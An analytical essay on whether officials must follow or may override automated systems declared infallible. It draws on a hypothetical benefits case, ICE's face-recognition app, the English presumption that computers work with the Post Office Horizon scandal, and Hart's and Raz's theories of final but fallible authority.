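# Duties of officials to override or defer to an automated system declared infallible

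## What it means to call a system infallible, and what an official can do with its output

Public bodies use automated systems to sort, score and decide people's cases, such as who receives a benefit, who may enter a country and whom to investigate. An official usually acts as an intermediary between the system and the person. Here, an *official* is anyone who exercises a public power or applies public rules to someone's case, from a front-line benefit assessor to a judge. An *output* is whatever the system returns in that case, such as a score, match, recommendation or decision. The systems range from short programs that apply fixed rules to machine-learning models, which derive their own patterns from data. Some institutions tell their staff that such a system is free of error, or operate as though it were. Their officials then need to know what duties they have, and to whom, when an output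 looks wrong.

In a hypothetical case, a country pays a winter heating allowance to anyone who has lived there for at least two years. Brandt, an officer at the benefits agency, is handling Sorley's application. The agency's system has searched the population register and returned "not entitled: resident fourteen months". Sorley has brought her a certificate of residence from a town hall in the same country, stamped thirty-one months ago. The agency's director has told all staff that the system is infallible.

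Brandt does not know which date is right. The town hall may have sent its records to the register late, or the system may have picked up a different Sorley. Equally, the certificate may be a forgery, or Sorley may have moved abroad soon after he got it and come back fourteen months ago.

### Infallible, reliable and final

A system is *infallible* if it cannot err, so any output it gives is guaranteed to be correct. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Infallibility* defines the word as "exemption or immunity from liability to error or failure", and Catholic doctrine holds that the Church's definitive teaching on faith and morals has this property. Under this definition, a system that has made no mistakes so far is not infallible if it is still liable to make one.

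A *reliable* system is correct in a stated share of a stated kind of case. For example, a register search might find the right person in 99 out of 100 applications. Any single result could still be wrong. Over 50,000 applications, the search would make about 500 errors, and the wrong results may look no different from the correct ones.

An output is *final* for a person who must act on it but cannot change it, whether or not it is correct. A prison sentence is final for the guard who locks the cell, but not for an appeal court that can shorten it.

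None of these properties implies another without an added premise. A spotless record does not make a system infallible, because the record covers only past cases and infallibility covers every case the system could meet. One would have to add that nothing in its data, code or use could ever produce a mistake. Reliability does not make an output final either. A weather service may be right nine days in ten, but its forecasts bind nobody unless a rule makes them binding. Even an infallible adviser might have no authority, if the law left a minister free to reject its advice. Finality does not require accuracy, since even the result of a coin toss can be final.

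An infallible system is a reliable guide for an official only if it answers the same question the official has to answer. This condition is easy to overlook, since a system that cannot err is right every time. Suppose that the agency's system reports the earliest entry in the register under a given identity number, and that it cannot get this wrong. Its outputs may still be a poor guide to how long people have lived in the country if town halls send their records late.

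The Catholic Encyclopedia argues the other way, from finality to infallibility. It maintains that the Church's central doctrines could never be final without infallibility, because nobody can reasonably treat a fallible teaching as beyond revision. This argument depends on the Church asking for inward and irrevocable assent to a truth for all time. A benefits agency asks only for conduct, so Brandt can post a refusal letter while believing it mistaken. The encyclopedia itself accepts that belief and conduct can differ. It says that if Galileo had possessed convincing evidence that the earth goes round the sun, he could have withheld his inner assent to the opposite theory, so long as he kept up "external obedience". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about courts, whose rulings can be final and still be wrong.

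Strictly, no single output can be infallible. In *Certitude*, a chapter on the Newman Reader site, the nineteenth-century theologian John Henry Newman says that infallibility belongs to persons and rules across all the cases they might deal with. A rule is infallible only if "it is unerring in all its possible applications", whereas a particular belief or statement is just true or false. *What is infallibility for?*, an essay on the Catholic doctrine, adds that a claim of infallibility is second-order, meaning that it concerns statements and not the things those statements describe. "Sorley has lived here for fourteen months" is about Sorley, while "The system cannot be wrong" is about the system's outputs, and the evidence for that second claim would have to come from how the register gets its entries and how the search works. The director's assurance therefore gives Brandt no new information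 about where Sorley was living two years ago.

A single mistake is enough to disprove a claim of infallibility. Newman wrote of claiming to be infallible himself that "one failure would shiver my claim to pieces", and the same holds for a system. If Brandt can show that Sorley arrived thirty-one months ago and stayed, she has shown both that the output is wrong and that the director is wrong about the system. The director can instead infer from the system's infallibility that the certificate must be false. Calling the system infallible does not settle which of them is right. But Brandt can be sure of one date without being infallible herself, just as Newman was certain of what he had done the day before while admitting that his memory sometimes failed him.

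### Three questions about one output

Brandt has to ask whether the output is correct, whether it binds her, and what she should do now. Whether it is correct depends on Sorley's movements and the two-year rule. Whether it binds her depends on who has the legal power to decide his application and whether that power includes departing from the system's output. What she should do depends on both answers, and on how much she can find out, how long Sorley can go without heating, and who else could look at the file.

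Whether an output is correct and whether it binds an officer are separate questions, and answering both does not settle what the officer should do. If Brandt thinks the output is probably wrong and knows that she may set it aside, she might still do better to ring the town hall first. A claim of infallibility, if true, answers only the question about correctness. Concluding that Brandt must send the letter also requires a rule that gives the output legal effect, and an agency that relies on the director's word alone has not supplied one.

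Her options come to five:

- *Execute* the output: send Sorley the refusal.
- *Check* it: look for information that bears on whether it is correct, for instance by comparing the date of birth in the register with the one on his passport.
- *Override* it: use a recognised power to replace it or set it aside.
- *Escalate* it: pass the doubted output to someone with power to review it, holding back action where possible.
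- *Refuse*: decline to carry it out when she has no power to override it.

An official *defers* when she acts on an output because the system gave it, without deciding the matter afresh. The word describes why she acts, so deferring is not a sixth option. Suppose two officers send Sorley the same refusal. One rang the town hall and learned that the certificate was a forgery. The other just read the screen, so only she deferred.

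An officer who overrides the system uses a power that the law or the agency has given her to replace its output with her own decision, so Sorley gets the allowance. An officer who refuses to act on the output has no such power, though the two can look alike to Sorley because neither officer does what the screen shows. After a refusal, the output stands, a colleague may post the letter that afternoon, and Sorley is no better off unless somebody with authority takes up his case. The officer who overrides must answer for whether her decision was sound and within her powers, while the officer who refuses must answer for having disobeyed.

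A change to a result counts as an override only if the agency's rules permit it, even when the official has the technical means to make it. If the rules let Brandt correct a wrong date and run the application again, doing so is one way of overriding. If she enters a different date without that permission to get the answer she wants, she has falsified a record.

### Three ways to stand to a system

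How many of the five options Brandt has depends on the role the agency has given her. The system may *advise*, so that its output is one document in the file and Brandt makes the decision. It may *decide unless she steps in*, so that a refusal, for example, goes out on Friday if nobody stops it. Or it may *decide and leave her to carry the decision out*, so that she only prints the letter and explains it to Sorley.

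| Arrangement | If the official does nothing | Can she override? | What else can she do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system advises | No decision takes effect | Yes, because the decision is hers | Execute, check or escalate; refusal hardly arises, since advice is not an order |
| The system decides unless she steps in | The output takes effect | Yes, though perhaps only before a deadline or on listed grounds | Execute, check or escalate; refuse where her power to step in runs out |
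| The system decides and she carries it out | The output stands, and a colleague may carry it out | No | Execute, check, escalate or refuse |

Governments already work with distinctions of this kind. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a decision as fully automated when the system makes it alone. It counts as partial automation both a score that an officer sees before deciding and a final decision by the system that an officer then reviews. The guide covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI, but it leaves out systems that merely apply a clear legal threshold, such as a minimum age of 18. Sorley's case shows how little comfort a clear threshold can give. Two years is as plain a test as 18, and the doubt is all about the date that goes into it. (On the guide's own examples, matching data from several sources and presenting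 the result to an officer does fall within the directive.)

Ferrari Zumbini (2026) proposes another three-way division, into human, automated and hybrid decisions, to replace the older legal contrast between acts where the law dictates the result and acts where the official has *discretion*, the legal freedom to choose among permissible decisions based on the case. This division suits a court deciding which safeguards apply, but "hybrid" is too broad for an official because it would cover both advice and a decision that she may stop. If Brandt is too busy or unsure to act, the case is delayed when the system only advises, but the refusal goes through when the system decides unless she steps in. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue or its absence instead of checking other information, also makes her more likely to let the refusal through.

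An officer who only carries out decisions can still check them, but she can use what she finds only to escalate the case. Assessors using an Australian aged-care tool were in this position. People still exercise judgement in such a system, but Ferrari Zumbini observes that public bodies increasingly exercise discretion in advance, when they design the algorithm. Zouridis et al. trace the idea of a "system-level bureaucracy" to 2002, when Bovens and Zouridis used it for large organisations such as tax departments. In such an organisation, Sorley's result is shaped mostly by the people who built the system, who will never meet him.

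The formal arrangement may differ from the one in force. An agency can turn advice into a decision without changing the software by telling officers never to depart from it. Conversely, a system can allow an override that an official is not authorized to use. The European Union's rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply systems that let overseers "disregard, override or reverse" an output or stop the system. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law postponed that duty to December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include eligibility for public benefits. Even if the system lets Brandt override its output in Sorley's case, her authority to do so also depends on the law and rules of her own agency.

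### Why an official is not an ordinary user

A driver who distrusts a navigation app can ignore it and, if the app was right, lose ten minutes. Brandt's position is different, first because her power is delegated. In *Fewings*, an English case of 1995, Mr Justice Laws said that individuals "may do anything … which the law does not prohibit", whereas a public body needs positive law to justify whatever it does. Public Law for Everyone's *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the "third source"* (2013) argues that this is too sweeping. Following the legal scholar Bruce Harris, the post accepts that government shares some of an ordinary person's liberties, such as making contracts and giving out information. But government cannot rely on those liberties to do something otherwise unlawful, to interfere with someone's legal rights, or to act where a statute already governs the field.

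A statutory allowance is such a field, so the narrower rule still applies to Brandt, whether she pays or refuses. She may not pay Sorley merely because she is convinced that he qualifies; she needs a power to pay. She also may not refuse him merely because a screen shows "not entitled". If the statute gives the allowance to people with two years' residence, she must base a refusal on the statute, not on the director's confidence in the software.

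Brandt also has duties to Sorley and to her superiors. The driver chose the app and suffers from its mistakes, but Sorley did not choose the system, cannot apply to another agency, and will be the one without heating. Her superiors may have good reasons for wanting every office to treat similar cases the same way. *The Civil Service code*, which sets the standards for civil servants in the United Kingdom, includes both kinds of duty. Civil servants must decide cases on their merits, correct errors as soon as possible, comply with the law, and not ignore inconvenient facts. They must also not frustrate a policy, once ministers or managers have settled it, by declining to take the action that follows from it.

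Sorley's certificate is an inconvenient fact, and using software to assess claims is a policy. The two duties need not conflict, since correcting one wrong date hardly obstructs that policy. But if the policy is that officers must never alter an output, Brandt would have to either ignore the certificate or obstruct the policy.

Escalation is the usual remedy. Brandt can send Sorley's file to a reviewer, which may be enough to get him his allowance, or she can object to the instruction itself. The Civil Service Commission, which hears complaints under *The Civil Service code*, advises civil servants whose instructions conflict with the code to raise the matter within their employer first. If they get no reasonable response, they can go to the commission. If that fails too and they still feel unable to carry out the instruction, their only remaining option under the code is to resign.

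## How a fallible system comes to be treated as free of error

Brandt's director told the staff that the system could not be wrong. Immigration officials in the United States have reportedly said nearly the same about a face-scanning app. A legal rule can have a similar effect even if nobody claims that a machine is perfect. English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Under that rule, the Post Office used figures from faulty accounting software to secure convictions of hundreds of innocent people. In either case, officials stop checking what they otherwise would have, and somebody else has to prove the mistake.

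### A face match and a birth certificate

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people from inside the United States. Its officers have a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed. Both agencies are part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which keeps a dated log of US immigration measures, summarises an internal DHS document on how the facial recognition app ICE uses works. An officer photographs someone, and the app sends the picture to a CBP service that searches government records for a matching face. If the search finds nothing, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search for them in the government's largest biometric database. ICE gives people no chance to decline, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years even if they match no one. According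 to a WIRED report in the same log, ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times by February 2026.

404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* quotes a statement by Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, that ICE officials had described an apparent match in the app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, the officials also said that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship—including a birth certificate" if the app identifies the person as an alien.

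This is a second-hand account from a politician who opposes the app. DHS has offered little to rebut it. When 404 Media reported in October 2025 that officers were scanning people in public, CBP confirmed that its agents used the app, but DHS would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". The Electronic Privacy Information Center and two dozen other groups hedged the claim in a letter to the DHS privacy chief, writing that officers "apparently" have the discretion to treat a match as definitive (EPIC, 2025).

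As Thompson words it, ICE permits officers to ignore a birth certificate but does not order them to. An officer who reads the certificate and releases the person has disobeyed no one, so the system is only advisory in the previous section's sense. But reading the certificate takes time and may prevent an arrest, so the permission is likely to change what officers do even though it does not bind them.

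The claim also runs two questions together. A face match connects a person to a record, and the record gives an immigration status. Even if the app always found the right person, the record could be out of date, for instance because she has become a citizen since someone last updated it. A birth certificate bears on citizenship more directly, because it gives the place of birth. (How much a match should count against a document is a matter of arithmetic, which comes later.)

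CBP does not treat its own technology as free of error. According to EPIC, when there is a problem with a match, CBP officers check federally issued identity documents. Airport security officers do the same. A 2023 DHS directive also barred staff from using face recognition as "the sole basis for law or civil enforcement related actions". EPIC asked DHS whether that directive was still in force. According to the tracking project, WIRED reported in February 2026 that DHS had removed its department-wide limits on face recognition before it approved the app.

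A doubtful face recognition match leads to a second look at a border post, but on the street it might end the inquiry. The technology cannot explain this difference. If anything, street matches would need more checking, because face recognition is less accurate with poor images and officers on the street are more likely to get them. ICE officials reportedly want their officers to treat a match as "definitive", but that is very weak evidence of how often the matches are right.

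404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* draws on a CBP official's testimony about a 2025 immigration raid in Oregon. Officers used the app on a woman they had detained, and it returned two different names, neither of them hers. One incident is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the app is not infallible. The officers could tell this without knowing who she was, because the two names identified different people and could not both be right. Had the app returned only the first name, they would have had a wrong answer with no sign that it was wrong.

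A person whom the app misidentifies now has very few ways to prove the mistake. If an officer may disregard a birth certificate, probably no other document the person carries would oblige the officer to reconsider. In immigration court, the government still has to establish that someone is not a citizen, but that hearing may come after days or weeks in detention. EPIC's letter cites one reported case in which ICE wrongly concluded that a US citizen could be deported, after "biometric confirmation of his identity".

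The tracking project's log, which runs to June 2026, lists no court ruling against the app and no withdrawal of it. According to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE’s use of mobile facial recognition*, Thompson has introduced a bill that would ban such apps except at ports of entry and require DHS to destroy the biometric data it has taken from citizens. Use of the app has spread. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, describe federal agents using it throughout a campaign in Minnesota that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests.

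Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE intends to offer a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies, including local police. CBP had already launched one for local officers in November 2025. After a scan, that app displays an instruction either to contact ICE so that it can detain the person or to let the person go. An instruction to contact ICE gives the officer no name to compare with, for example, a driving licence.

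### The presumption that a computer was working

Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have applied a presumption that the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it is not. As Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*, a presumption therefore also determines who has the burden of proof.

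The law used to require proof that a computer was working properly instead of presuming it. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could admit a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault could not have affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it. Parliament did so in a 1999 Act, and the common-law presumption took its place.

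Suppose that a shop's computer shows £20,000 missing from the tills and the police charge the manager with theft. Section 69 required the prosecutor to produce evidence that the computer was working before the court could rely on the printout. Under the presumption, the court can assume that the computer was working unless the manager points to some evidence of a fault. If she does, the prosecutor must prove that it was working.

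Someone challenging computer evidence does not have to prove the fault itself. Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, describes the threshold for rebuttal as low in principle, and the Ministry of Justice says it is enough to show that the software *may* not have been working correctly. English law therefore formally treats computers as fallible. A judge could not dismiss contrary evidence just because the computer disagreed, so the law gives such evidence more weight than ICE reportedly does.

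Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed for a rebuttal is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system. The manager has the printout and her own word, while her employer or its software supplier has the error logs, the list of known bugs and the engineers who could explain them. If she asks for the logs, she will have to say why they are relevant, but the best reason she could give is a fault that she would need the logs to find. Green argues that when rebuttal is not realistic, the presumption stops assisting justice and starts to cause miscarriages of justice.

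*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, notes that the problem arises not only in criminal trials but also in payment disputes, where a customer may have to contest a bank's own records.

### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who run local branches and are mostly self-employed, had to balance their cash against Horizon's figures and make up any shortfall. Some of the shortfalls were not real, and in 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could make a branch's accounts show a loss that had not happened.

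The Post Office had its own investigators and brought most of the prosecutions itself, so the same institution ran the Horizon software, vouched for it, and decided whom to charge based on its figures. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal reviewed the Post Office's conduct. For years, the Post Office had maintained that Horizon was robust and reliable. When Horizon showed a shortfall, investigators treated the money as missing and expected the subpostmaster to explain it. They did not properly investigate whether a software error had produced the figure, and in the cases at the centre of the appeal there was no independent proof that any cash was missing. Prosecutors did not tell the defence what the Post Office knew about Horizon's faults.

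The judges held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. It had treated a figure from an unreliable system as an undoubted loss and left each defendant to prove that no loss had occurred, while withholding material that might have helped them do so. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a copy of the official record of the House of Lords, Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, recalls courts hearing computer evidence on the assumption that nobody could fault or question it. That overstates the law, which always allowed a challenge, but it fairly describes the position of a subpostmaster with no access to Horizon's logs.

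Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* reports over 900 wrongful cases. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton*. Reviewing the rest individually would have taken years, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds of them together.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, but Parliament left those convictions out of the Act. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes delays in the department's review of them as late as July 2026. The Act also did not cover cases involving Capture, the program that some branches used before Horizon, of which there are fewer than 30. Beamish told the Lords that Capture ran from floppy disks that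 could become corrupted and that the program itself was wrong. The government has agreed to compensate Capture's victims, but the Post Office opposed the first appeal against a Capture conviction to reach the Court of Appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was left waiting for the result.

The presumption may be less to blame than the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about Horizon's bugs. Prosecutors in England have a duty to disclose material that could help the defence, and that duty applied throughout. If the Post Office had met it, many defendants could have reached Mason's low threshold and sent the burden back to the prosecution. On this view, changing the rules of evidence would address the wrong problem.

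Section 69 probably would not have saved the subpostmasters either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a witness did not have to be a computer expert to prove that a computer was working, as long as they were familiar with it. The witness in that case was a store detective. The Post Office could surely have found someone to give similar evidence about Horizon.

Still, the two failures probably made each other worse. Because of the presumption, prosecutors did not have to call a witness to say that Horizon was working, so they did not have to ask anyone whether it was. Non-disclosure then kept from the defence the evidence it needed to rebut the presumption.

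### Whether to keep the presumption

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords that Parliament bring back section 69. In March she offered a milder version, under which a court would have to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable, but only if someone could reasonably challenge it. She withdrew both proposals. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that the minister seemed to prefer changing the rules of criminal procedure, as Parallel Parliament records. The presumption still appeared to be in force in December 2026.

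The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of making someone prove in every case that a computer had worked, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). It approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. The drafts were modest, since their stated purpose was to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions. When the committee made its next set of rules in June, it did not change the part on hearsay, where the drafts belonged.

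The committee's worry about cost is the main argument for the presumption. Ministers told the Lords in 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a change in the burden of proof could delay prosecutions generally. For simple devices, the expense would also achieve little. A breathalyser measures one thing, and a technician can test it against a sample of known strength. The Ministry of Justice proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude breathalyser readouts, text messages and photographs.

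Complex software may fail only in particular circumstances, such as when a user presses certain keys in a certain order or a connection drops halfway through a transaction. Thousands of branches can have correct accounts on the same day that one shows a false shortfall, so the system's general record is weak evidence about the figure in dispute. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, points out that the machine-learning models now coming into use also give uncertain outputs. A face-recognition program can work as its makers intended and still pick the wrong person, so presuming that it was working properly does not establish that its match was right.

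In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Baroness Kidron countered the argument from cost by asking how evidence so pervasive could be allowed to stay above the law. Arbuthnot added that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of reliability and that their criminal courts still function. The comparison shows that stricter rules are workable, but not what they cost. A narrower reform would keep the presumption for simple devices and make prosecutors who rely on complex software disclose its known faults from the start. That would deal with the subpostmasters' main difficulty without requiring prosecutors to prove that every cash register works.

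### What a declaration changes

Officials can presume that a computer is right even when no statement or rule tells them to. The American legal scholar Danielle Citron observed in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that hearing officers, who decide appeals against public agencies' decisions, tend to presume that a computer is infallible. Someone like Sorley would go to a hearing to have a wrong output corrected. If the hearing officer starts with the same belief as the agency's director, Sorley has to overcome it in both of them.

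Suppose the register search in Brandt's agency gets 500 applications in 50,000 wrong. Its error rate stays the same after the director calls it infallible. Before then, Brandt and her colleagues might have caught some of the errors by comparing certificates with the screen. Afterwards, each of the 500 applicants has to prove the mistake alone, without access to the system, to an agency that has already announced that the system makes no mistakes.

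## Whether a system's authority depends on its being right

*Practical authority*, the standing to give directives that others have a duty to follow, does not require infallibility. Courts, referees and arbitrators have it although everyone knows that they make mistakes. A director who calls a system infallible, usually to get staff to follow its outputs without argument, assumes that it has authority only if it is right. So does an officer who catches the system in a mistake and concludes that she no longer has to follow it. Legal philosophers disagree about why fallible institutions have authority, and about how many mistakes an authority can make before people may stop obeying it.

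### A ruling can be final and still be wrong

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart describes a game whose players at first apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. They then appoint a scorer and make his rulings final. Hart accepts that "the score is what the scorer says it is" in the sense that the scorer's count decides the game. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as best he can. If he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but he has still made a mistake.

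Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to announce. Players can only try to predict what he will announce, because they have no rule by which to dispute it. In an ordinary game, a player who disputes the score applies the same rule as the scorer, though without official effect. Hart first describes the rulings in scorer's discretion as both final and infallible, then corrects himself, saying that the question of fallibility would be meaningless because there would be nothing for the scorer to get right or wrong.

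The word "discretion" can blur this contrast. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, sets out the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between a decision that nobody can review and a decision that no standard governs. Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant can choose the wrong men even if nobody reviews his choice. If the lieutenant instead tells him to take any five men he likes, any five will satisfy the order.

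Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court accepted that a final court can be wrong. In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about when federal courts may re-examine state convictions, he wrote that the justices were not final because they were infallible, but were "infallible only because we are final". Taken literally, this would mean that the court was playing scorer's discretion, a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. But Jackson also predicted in the same passage that a super-Supreme Court, if one existed, would reverse a good many of the Supreme Court's reversals of state courts, which he could say only if he thought his own court made mistakes. His remark about infallibility is a joke about how a last court appears to those who cannot appeal from it.

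### When a system is infallible by definition

Under the two-year rule, the register search can be right or wrong about how long Sorley has lived in the country. If the legislature rewrote the rule to give the allowance to anyone the system lists as entitled, Sorley's certificate would be irrelevant. The system could not list the wrong people, because being listed would be what entitled them to the allowance. It would be infallible by definition, but so would a program that picked names at random.

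The director cannot make the system's output the standard just by announcing it, because only someone with the power to change the rule of entitlement can do that. The director would not want to either, since claiming that the system is never wrong about residence assumes that there is a fact about residence for it to be right about.

A legislature could also keep the two-year rule and make the system's finding conclusive. That would be Hart's ordinary game with a scorer. If Sorley had lived in the country for thirty-one months, the system's finding of fourteen months would bind Brandt even though it was false.

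Even a lottery can usually be judged by a standard outside its own output. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its annual visa lottery because a programming error had caused the computer to select most of the winners from the first two days of applications. The law required a random draw, so the results were wrong even though no particular person had deserved to win.

Officials may drift towards what Hart calls "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer says it is, without anyone changing the law. Hart allows that a game can survive some plainly wrong rulings. But if they become frequent, or the scorer abandons the scoring rule, then at some point, which Hart doesn't specify, the players either reject his rulings or are playing a different game. The Post Office came close to that point when its investigators took shortfalls shown by Horizon, its accounting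 system, as proof of missing money. In dealing with subpostmasters, it treated a branch as owing more or less whatever Horizon showed. The Court of Appeal could quash subpostmasters' convictions because English law still required proof that somebody had taken something before it counted as theft.

### Whether Hart's distinction contradicts itself

Kristan, in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, argues that Hart's position ends in a contradiction. A version in Slovene, *V kakšnem smislu so dokončne sodne odločbe lahko pravno zmotne* (2016), sets out the steps. If a final court decision is legally incorrect, and the law makes it correct to comply with final court decisions, then it is legally correct to do what is legally incorrect. Kristan compares this with Bertrand Russell's puzzle about a barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves. Such a barber can neither shave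 himself nor leave himself unshaved, so he cannot exist. Kristan suggests that a legally incorrect final decision cannot exist either.

Kristan considers several replies. One could drop the assumption that people must comply with final decisions, but the theory would then apply only to primitive legal orders that have no final decisions. One could say that the rule the court broke binds officials, while the duty to comply binds private individuals. Kristan answers that officials must comply with final decisions too. Or one could treat the case as an ordinary conflict between two legal rules, which lawyers settle by asking which ranks higher. The duty to comply has constitutional rank, so it prevails over any lower-ranking rule. If it conflicts with another constitutional rule, the courts settle the conflict by interpretation, in a final decision. Kristan concludes that the final decision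 is correct in either case.

Officials have a duty to decide within the law and a duty to treat even an incorrect decision as binding until it is changed, but these duties concern different acts. Suppose that a judge fines someone £500 when the legal maximum is £300. The judge was wrong to impose that fine, but the next day the court's staff and the judge are correct to treat it as in force until someone with the power to change it does so. The law would contradict itself only if it both required and forbade the same act, all things considered. Ranking the rules shows that complying is correct, not that the judge chose the right sum.

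*Final But Not Infallible. Two Dimensions Of Judicial Decisions* (1998) offers a way to describe the difference. A judge who finds someone guilty declares him guilty, which makes him guilty in law, and also asserts that the facts and the law support that verdict. If the assertion is false, that may be a reason to set the declaration aside, but the declaration stands until someone does so. Similarly, the output "not entitled: resident fourteen months" can take effect as a refusal while being false as a report about Sorley.

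In *Another way to meet Hart's challenge*, Kristan (2018) proposes that final decisions are not legally fallible. On his account, anyone who judges a case presupposes that the decision agrees with the authoritative sources of law, and a critic challenges that presupposition. This fits a supreme court better than a benefits agency. Hart concedes that calling a supreme court wrong changes nobody's rights within the legal system. But a refusal of benefit commonly goes to a reviewer who can reverse it, and the reviewer needs some idea of what would make it a mistake. Even on Kristan's view, Brandt could object that the output does not agree with the statute.

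### Raz: authority as a service

Hart explains how a wrong ruling can bind people, but not why anyone should put up with a ruler who errs. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to answer that question with his *service conception*, on which an authority earns obedience by helping people do what they already had reason to do. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz describes the problem as how one person could ever be justified in subjecting her will to another's.

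Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the parts of the theory. Under the *normal justification thesis*, someone has legitimate authority over you if you would better comply with the reasons that already apply to you by accepting their directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons yourself. An *independence condition* restricts this to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for yourself. Under the *dependence thesis*, an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. According to the *pre-emption thesis*, a directive replaces those reasons rather than being weighed alongside them.

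Raz uses the example of an arbitrator in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two people take a dispute to her, and she should decide it on the merits of their claims. Once she has decided, neither may reopen those merits, because they went to her to settle the dispute. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) uses the example of a speed limit. A driver who works out the safe speed afresh on every road will probably do worse in the long run than one who keeps to the limit.

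Pre-emption restricts what people do more than what they think. The losing party in an arbitration may still believe, and say, that the arbitrator was wrong. (Whether a reliable source should also replace one's own evidence when forming a belief is a separate question, about epistemic authority.) If the system had this kind of authority over Brandt, she could not pay Sorley based on her own view of the certificate, but she could still ring the town hall and send the file to a reviewer.

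The arbitrator's decision can also be challenged on some grounds. Raz mentions bribery, drunkenness, and important new evidence that turns up unexpectedly. The last ground matters for software because a register search cannot find a paper certificate that nobody has entered.

#### Jurisdiction and clear mistakes

Every authority of this kind has limits. Placani explains that a directive excludes the reasons it replaces, however weighty, but only within those limits. A column in *Building*, a construction trade magazine, applies the idea to adjudicators, who settle building disputes quickly, and compares them to referees. An adjudicator's decision is void if it answers a question that nobody referred to him, but a wrong answer to the right question is binding, at least in the English and Welsh courts.

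An agency that makes a register search decisive on length of residence has not given the search any authority over whether a certificate is forged. A search that returns the record of a different person named Sorley is harder to classify. Arguably, it has made no finding about the applicant. But if the task the agency gave it includes matching people to records, a wrong match is a mistake within its jurisdiction.

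Raz also distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones, using the example of adding about thirty numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, although it may be out by less than one. Another total may be out by thousands, and nobody could tell without redoing the sum. If an authority's great mistakes were not binding, the authority would be useless, because people would have to redo its work to find out whether its decisions bound them. An exception for clear mistakes would not have this drawback, but Raz takes no position on whether such an exception exists.

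Some legal systems uphold arbitrators' awards even when they are wrong, but make an exception for some arithmetical mistakes. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Court rules arbitrator inflated award by over $9,000 after mistakenly including unsuccessful counterclaim* describes an English judgment on when a court may interfere with an award. The judge said the test was whether the process had been fair, not whether the answer was right, and that even irrational reasoning was not enough by itself. But "an arithmetical mistake of the 2 + 2 = 5 variety" might amount to a failure to conduct the proceedings fairly. NZDRC's *It pays to check* reports on a tribunal that made a US$54 million error by adding an adjustment it should have subtracted. The court treated this as a failure to do what the tribunal had said it intended to do, partly because the tribunal had admitted the error.

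*Windows onto Jewish Legal Culture* explains that the rulings of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, bound even scholars who disagreed with them. But if the court had made an obvious and objective mistake, scholars were forbidden to follow the ruling.

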